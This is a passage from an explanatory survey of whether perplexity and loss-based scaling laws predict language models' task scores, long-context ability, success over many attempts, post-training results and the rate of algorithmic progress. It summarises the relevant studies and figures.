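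Small models need this much searching because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. Four random tries have about a 28 percent chance of finding a good combination at the smaller size and a 73 percent chance at the larger. The search is practical because 65,536 runs at 4 million parameters use as much compute as one run at a billion.

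Even a well-tuned law's predictions become less certain far from the data it was fitted to. When Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted the same law to separate samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data, but the estimates of E varied widely. This uncertainty can affect which design researchers choose when they compare extrapolated curves. In one comparison, researchers tested two placements for a transformer's normalization layers, which keep its internal values in a stable range. One placement was better at every size tested. In the extrapolated curves, the other eventually overtook it if each placement had its own E, but not if they shared one.

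How far a scaling law can predict accurately depends on the setup. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) accurately predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens from experiments that used 300 times less computing power. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the 2022 formula on its creators' data. The formula fit the full dataset well, but when it was fitted only to the runs that used less computing power, its predictions got worse as the gap in computing power between those runs and the predicted ones grew.

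### From loss to task scores

Gadre and colleagues also proposed a formula for the second step:

Err = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Err is the share of questions a model gets wrong, averaged over a set of tasks, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. Since perplexity is e^L, the formula can also be written as Err = ε − k × perplexity^(−γ). The error is near ε when perplexity is very high, and it falls as perplexity falls. The formula predicted the average error of a model with 6.9 billion parameters to within one percentage point, based on experiments that used a twentieth of the computing power.

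That average covered 17 tasks, which the researchers had picked from 46 because at least one small model beat chance on each by 10 points or more. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined all 46 separately. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On some of the other 28, scores got worse as loss improved, or changed direction partway. On others, scores improved too erratically to forecast or showed no trend. Some tasks showed breakthrough scaling, in which scores stayed flat and then rose sharply, so the rise was hard to predict from models on the flat part.

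An average can be smooth even when many of its parts are not, so these results are compatible with the accurate forecast of the average across the 17 tasks. But a developer who cares about one task can't count on the same accuracy. Some of the irregularity came from how the experiments were set up. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in the data from Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean curve in data from another group, which used more answer choices and different models. On the reading test BoolQ, the other group's results showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

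The choice of validation text, the text used to measure loss, can even change which training data looks better. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, a mixture of web pages, books, code and other sources, by their scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. The RedPajama models scored higher than C4 models with the same loss on C4 text, but lower than C4 models with the same loss on a collection of computer code. A likely reason is that C4 contains very little code, so a model trained on it has to be stronger in other ways to predict code as well as a RedPajama model does.

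### Why training data matters

Loss is a much better guide when the training data stays the same. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared over 6,000 saved versions of models, including transformers and Mamba, a design that processes text differently. It plotted each model's loss on ordinary text against its loss on the correct answers to test questions. Models trained on the same data fell on nearly the same curve, whatever their size or architecture. Changing the training data moved the curve a lot, while changing the tokenizer usually moved it only slightly.

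Two of their Llama models, each with 417 million parameters, had the same average validation loss of 3.58. The one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages, had an average loss of 4.04 on the test answers, and the one trained on C4 had 4.78. Most of the difference came from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, where the FineWeb-Edu model had a loss of 2.24 and the C4 model 5.33. On two tests of everyday reasoning, the C4 model was slightly better. Replacing Llama with Mamba changed the average test loss by 0.16 for FineWeb-Edu and 0.03 for C4.

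These findings conflict less with the 39 percent result than they seem to, partly because Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on the correct answer. Most task scores instead count how often a model gives that answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 1 percent and the best wrong answer 0.5 percent. After more training, those probabilities rise to 2 and 3 percent. The loss on the right answer has fallen by 1 bit, but the model now gets the question wrong. The Mamba models followed a smooth loss curve on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, but never scored above chance.

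Models with equal loss can have roughly equal task scores even if nobody could have predicted those scores from smaller models. This can happen when models trained on the same data share a curve of score against loss that is flat, jagged or bent. There is some evidence that models share a single curve for accuracy too. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of several sizes, trained with different methods for stretching a limited supply of text, and found that their average accuracy on five tasks followed a single curve against validation loss. But averaging tends to hide irregularities, so this is weaker evidence about individual tasks.

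Developers can therefore use loss to choose between two architectures trained on the same data, but to choose between two training datasets, they need to test the models on the tasks themselves.

### Predicting scores from individual tokens

An average loss treats every token as equally important, and some researchers have tried to predict task scores from the losses on individual tokens instead. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) gave each token in 550 examples a weight learned from the known scores of other models. They then used an S-shaped curve to predict accuracy from the weighted loss. For unseen models from several families, the typical error on MMLU fell from about 15 percentage points with the plain average to 4, and on grade-school math problems from 27 to 8. The method did better on five of six benchmarks and slightly worse on HellaSwag, which asks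 models to pick the best ending for a passage. Most of the examples came from the benchmarks themselves, so it is less clear how well the weights would work for a new kind of task.

Ge and colleagues also tried predicting scores from the loss on correct answers alone, but this was less accurate than using the plain average on all six benchmarks. They think differences in training data explain this, which would fit the finding that each dataset has its own curve.

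*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the formula with a small neural network. The network takes the probabilities a language model gave to 256,000 tokens, along with the model's task scores from the first 20 percent of training, and predicts the later scores. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves based on average loss, even though those curves used the true future losses.

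Much of that improvement came from the early task scores. A version of the network given only those scores predicted more accurately than the S-shaped curves on nine of the ten benchmarks for which Hu and colleagues give separate results. Adding the average token probability made its predictions worse on eight of the ten, but adding the individual token probabilities improved them on all ten.

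## Why a lower perplexity need not mean a more capable model

Speech researchers found in the 1990s that an average over all tokens can miss what matters for a task. A speech recognizer uses both the sound of an utterance and a language model's estimate of which words are likely. Researchers had long assumed that a language model with a lower perplexity would lead to fewer wrong words, but by the end of the decade they had many examples of models with much lower perplexity that left the error rate unchanged or even raised it.

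In *Towards Improved Language Model Evaluation Measures*, Clarkson and Robinson (1999) compared two models with the same perplexity but different speech recognition error rates. One was a trigram model trained on the full dataset. The other was a mixture model, which blends small models of different topics or styles, and they cut its training data to 42 percent so that its perplexity would match. Both scored 134.4, but the word error rate was 37.9 percent with the trigram model and 39.3 percent with the mixture. The distribution of probabilities given to the actual words was also almost the same for both models, so the difference in error rate had to come from the probabilities given to words that were not spoken. A recognizer chooses among competing words, but log loss depends only on the probability of the actual word and ignores how the model divides the rest among the alternatives.

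Perplexity still separated good models from bad ones, but it was unreliable for close comparisons between different designs. Across 50 language models, its correlation with word error rate was 0.955. Using the logarithm of perplexity raised the correlation to 0.966, and adding a small weight for the model's own uncertainty about the next word raised it only to 0.971. When Clarkson and Robinson used the new measure to tune their mixtures, error rates fell by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points.

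### When a few tokens decide the answer

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, 10 of which answer a question, and a model gives every token a probability of 0.1, so its perplexity is 10. If the model improves only on the answer, giving each of those 10 tokens a probability of 0.9, its chance of producing the whole answer rises from one in ten billion to 35 percent, but its perplexity falls only to 9.78. Raising the probability of the other 990 tokens from 0.1 to just over 0.102 would lower perplexity by the same amount without making the answer more likely.

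The difference between perplexity and capability matters most for long documents. Many developers have cited low perplexity on long texts as evidence that their models can use tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens of context. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) argues that a model may achieve low perplexity just by using nearby text well. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared nine models and found almost no correlation (−0.18) between the models' perplexity on government reports and their scores on LongBench, a set of tasks with long inputs.

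When perplexity fails to reflect a model's ability, the cause could be the log score or the averaging over tokens. To find out which, Fang and colleagues used a test in which the model has to find one numbered entry in a long list. Most of the expected answer repeats the question, and only the number depends on the list. As the prompt grew from 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, perplexity on the number closely tracked the model's accuracy, while perplexity on the rest of the answer hardly did.

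Ordinary text doesn't come with the answers marked, so Fang and colleagues looked for tokens that depend on distant context. For each token, they computed

log P(token | full context) − log P(token | a short stretch just before it)

where the short stretch might be 64 tokens. A token counts as a key token if this difference is large and the token is also fairly likely given the full context. The second condition removes tokens that are hard to predict either way. In the government reports, the difference exceeded 2 nats, a more than sevenfold rise in probability, for under 10 percent of tokens.

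Perplexity on the key tokens alone had a correlation of −0.96 with LongBench scores. On two other long-context tests, the correlation was −0.86 and −0.84, while ordinary perplexity had a slightly positive correlation, even though lower perplexity should go with higher scores. The sample was only nine models, and the method needs a separate, capable model to pick the key tokens. When each model picked its own, the measure didn't distinguish strong models from weak ones. But the log score tracked test results well when it was limited to the right tokens, so the problem here came mostly from averaging over all of them.

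### A failure that the average hides

In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved that a model can have a low average loss on a string it copies wrongly. In their task, a model reads a string of zeros and ones and must copy it. Suppose that, at every length, a transformer can copy some string correctly with at least a fixed level of confidence in every bit. Then, at every sufficiently great length, there is another string that it copies wrongly, with an average loss at most slightly above what that confidence level implies. If the model is completely certain of the strings it copies correctly, its average loss on these wrongly copied strings approaches zero.

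The proof uses an earlier theorem that changing a single bit of a long enough input barely changes a transformer's output probabilities. A model that sees the familiar string with one bit flipped will therefore still write out the original string, which is wrong at the flipped bit. This error produces one large loss, which is divided by the length of the string when the losses are averaged. If the model gave the right bit a one-in-a-million chance, the loss is 13.8 nats, which adds only 0.0014 nats to an average over 10,000 bits.

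The theorem applies to transformers with the kinds of position encoding that most current models use. It also assumes that the model always outputs the most likely bit and never gives any bit a probability of exactly zero. It guarantees that such strings exist, but not that they are common. Veličković and colleagues tested the idea on a small transformer and on Google's Gemma 3 4B, using a string of zeros and the same string ending in a one. As the strings got longer, the probability of the correct last bit fell sharply, while the average losses on the two strings became closer. Gemma's results were noisy, partly because it sometimes predicted an early end to its answer.

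### Confidence and accuracy

Veličković and colleagues also think something is wrong with the log score itself, apart from any averaging. Take a model that answers yes-or-no questions, gets a share a of them right, and always gives its chosen answer the probability c. Its average log loss is

−a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

The table gives the resulting perplexity for three such models, and for two of them after a change of confidence.

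| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.65 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.99 | 2.01 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.74 |
| B, less confident | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.53 |
| C, more confident | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.38 |

Someone choosing among the first three models by perplexity would pick A, which has the lowest perplexity but also the lowest accuracy. To match A's perplexity at a confidence of 0.99, B would have to be right 89 percent of the time.

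A proper score is supposed to penalize B's overconfidence. B gives its answers a probability of 99 percent but is wrong 15 times in 100, so anyone who bet on its probabilities would lose money. Lowering its confidence to 0.85 brings its perplexity down to 1.53 without changing any answers. When all three models' confidence matches their accuracy, perplexity ranks them correctly. If only the answers matter, it makes sense to correct each model's confidence using a separate set of questions before comparing perplexities.

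This remedy depends on the test resembling the questions used to fit the correction. Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, using strings of up to 16 bits, and saved a copy of it every 100 training steps. On new strings of the same lengths, the correlation between the copies' loss and their score was −0.94, close to the ideal of −1. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive. The copy with the best score on the long strings had one of the worst perplexities and was one of the most confident. A correction fitted to the short strings, where the confidence was mostly justified, would not have helped with the long ones.

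### Success over many attempts

People often let a model try a problem many times and keep an answer that passes a check, such as a program that passes its tests. Success then depends on whether good answers are probable enough for one to turn up. If each attempt has probability p of producing a good answer, the chance of getting at least one in N independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Two imaginary models show how this can come apart from average loss. Each faces two problems with one right answer apiece.

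| | Even model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer, problem 1 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Probability of the right answer, problem 2 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Perplexity per answer | 20 | 14.9 |
| Expected share solved in 1 attempt | 5% | 45% |
| Expected share solved in 100 attempts | 99% | 70% |

The uneven model has the lower perplexity and does far better with one attempt, but it does clearly worse with a hundred.

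*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a measure suited to this case, called the coverage profile. Responses are drawn from a reference distribution, such as the one behind the training data. The profile is the fraction of them to which the model gives less than about 1/N of the probability that the reference does, so lower is better. If the reference always gives the right answer, the even model's profile at N = 100 is 0 and the uneven model's is 0.5, because the uneven model almost never solves the second problem.

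Excess loss is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio, reference probability over model probability. Coverage concerns only how often the ratio is very large. The two are connected, since for N above e

coverage profile ≤ excess loss / (ln N − 1)

but the excess loss here is the total for the whole response, which generally grows with length. An excess of 0.05 nats per token comes to 50 nats over 1,000 tokens. At N = 1,000 the bound is then about 8.5, which is useless for a probability. Conversely, a model that never saw a one-in-a-thousand response in training may give it a probability of zero. Its expected loss is infinite, though it fails to cover only one response in a thousand.

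Chen and colleagues saw the difference in small models trained on a graph-reasoning task. Excess loss fell steadily during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted success better than excess loss did. Their main theorem shows that, when some model in the class under study matches the data, minimizing log loss improves coverage faster than it improves the loss itself, so they don't conclude that developers should stop training on log loss. Nobody can compute coverage exactly without knowing the true probabilities, so they propose methods that compare candidate models with one another.

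### After post-training

Most models that people use have gone through post-training, often with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers or finished tasks. That reward does not depend on how well the model predicts other people's wording. A model that learns to answer in one style puts most of its probability on that style, so it could become worse at predicting web pages while getting better at answering questions. A reasoning model also does much of its work in intermediate steps that it writes before answering, and it can't write those steps during a perplexity test on a fixed text.

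A model's perplexity before post-training could still indicate how good it will be afterward. Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which starting from a better text predictor did not lead to better results. The best evidence for a link comes from chess. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of 5 million to a billion parameters to predict moves in human games from the website Lichess. They then trained the models on examples of reasoning written out in chess moves, and finally used reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding a model only if every move of its solution was right.

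Models with lower pretraining loss tended to score higher on puzzles after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.93 at the smallest amount of reinforcement learning considered and 0.99 at the largest. Pretraining loss predicted scores less well before reinforcement learning than after a lot of it. However, the models had the same architecture and learned from the same pool of games, and pretraining loss is known to be a better guide when the data stays the same.

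Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model with a billion parameters, saved at 14 points between 10 and 200 billion tokens of training on mostly mathematical text. This is weaker evidence because loss falls as training goes on, so anything else that improves with training would predict the results too.

The close link with pretraining loss held for success on the first attempt. Reinforcement learning improved success within 16 attempts much less, and in the larger models that rate stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. More pretraining often improved it more than reinforcement learning did. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning raised the probability of some correct moves that had started below 5 percent, but it also strengthened some wrong moves that the model already preferred.

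### Perplexity as a gauge of AI progress

Researchers have also used perplexity to measure how fast the field improves. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected results for more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023 on Wikipedia text and the Penn Treebank, an older test set. They adapted the 2022 scaling law so that each year multiplies the effective size of a model and of its training data by a fixed factor. They estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given perplexity halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The conference version of the paper gives a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months.

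That rate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2014 to 2023, although Ho and colleagues found no gain that large in their data. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that developers choose how much data to use after seeing how good their methods are. If those with better methods use less data, the fit underestimates how much data helps and attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time. The fitted exponent for data was about 0.04, while experiments that hold the methods fixed give 0.37. Whitfill's first-pass estimate is that the fit overstates the rate of progress about ninefold, but he stresses that the exponents could differ for other reasons and that the fit could instead understate the rate.

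A rate nine times slower would shrink the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold, because progress compounds, but that is probably too low. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and measured a combined gain of 7.9-fold. When they added other studies' estimates for the innovations they hadn't tested, the total was still below 100-fold.

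They attribute most of the remaining gap to scale. Transformers needed 7.9 times less computing power than LSTMs, an older design, to reach one level of loss, but 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to the computing power of 2023, their results account for a 3,360-fold gain. The move to transformers and the better split between model size and data make up 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. Their largest model had 29 million parameters, so this is a long extrapolation. If it holds, much of the progress that seemed to come from many new ideas came from a few whose benefits increased as computing budgets grew. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that growing budgets may also have led researchers to develop methods that suit large models.

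None of these figures covers post-training, because they are based on text prediction. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used capability scores for models from 2023 to 2025 and included post-training. It found that the computing power needed to match a given score fell 16- to 60-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold in Ho and colleagues. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also used benchmark scores, and its estimates were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho calls Whitfill's objection potentially devastating for his own paper and estimates progress at around 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. He thinks much of the gain comes from better data.

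Forecasters have also had trouble with perplexity as a measure. Metaculus' *Best Penn Treebank perplexity of 2019?* closed at 50.1, against a community forecast of 39.6. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best perplexity score by a language model*, asked the same about the end of 2024. The median forecast from eighteen people was 19.95, but Metaculus annulled the question, and the posted result gives no reason.

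Outsiders would have struggled to measure the leading models' perplexity in any case. Some commercial services report probabilities for the tokens a model writes, but calculating perplexity requires probabilities for a text the user supplies. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, can compute perplexity only through vLLM, a program for running models whose weights are available, either directly or on Amazon's SageMaker service.

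Tests of finished work avoid the problem because they require only the output. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Perplexity could not have shown how close models were to this result, since Shlegeris and colleagues had found that models as small as GPT-2 already predicted text better than people. However, models soon reach the top of the scale on task tests. Few of these tests stay useful for as long as the eleven years over which Ho and colleagues could follow perplexity on the same texts.
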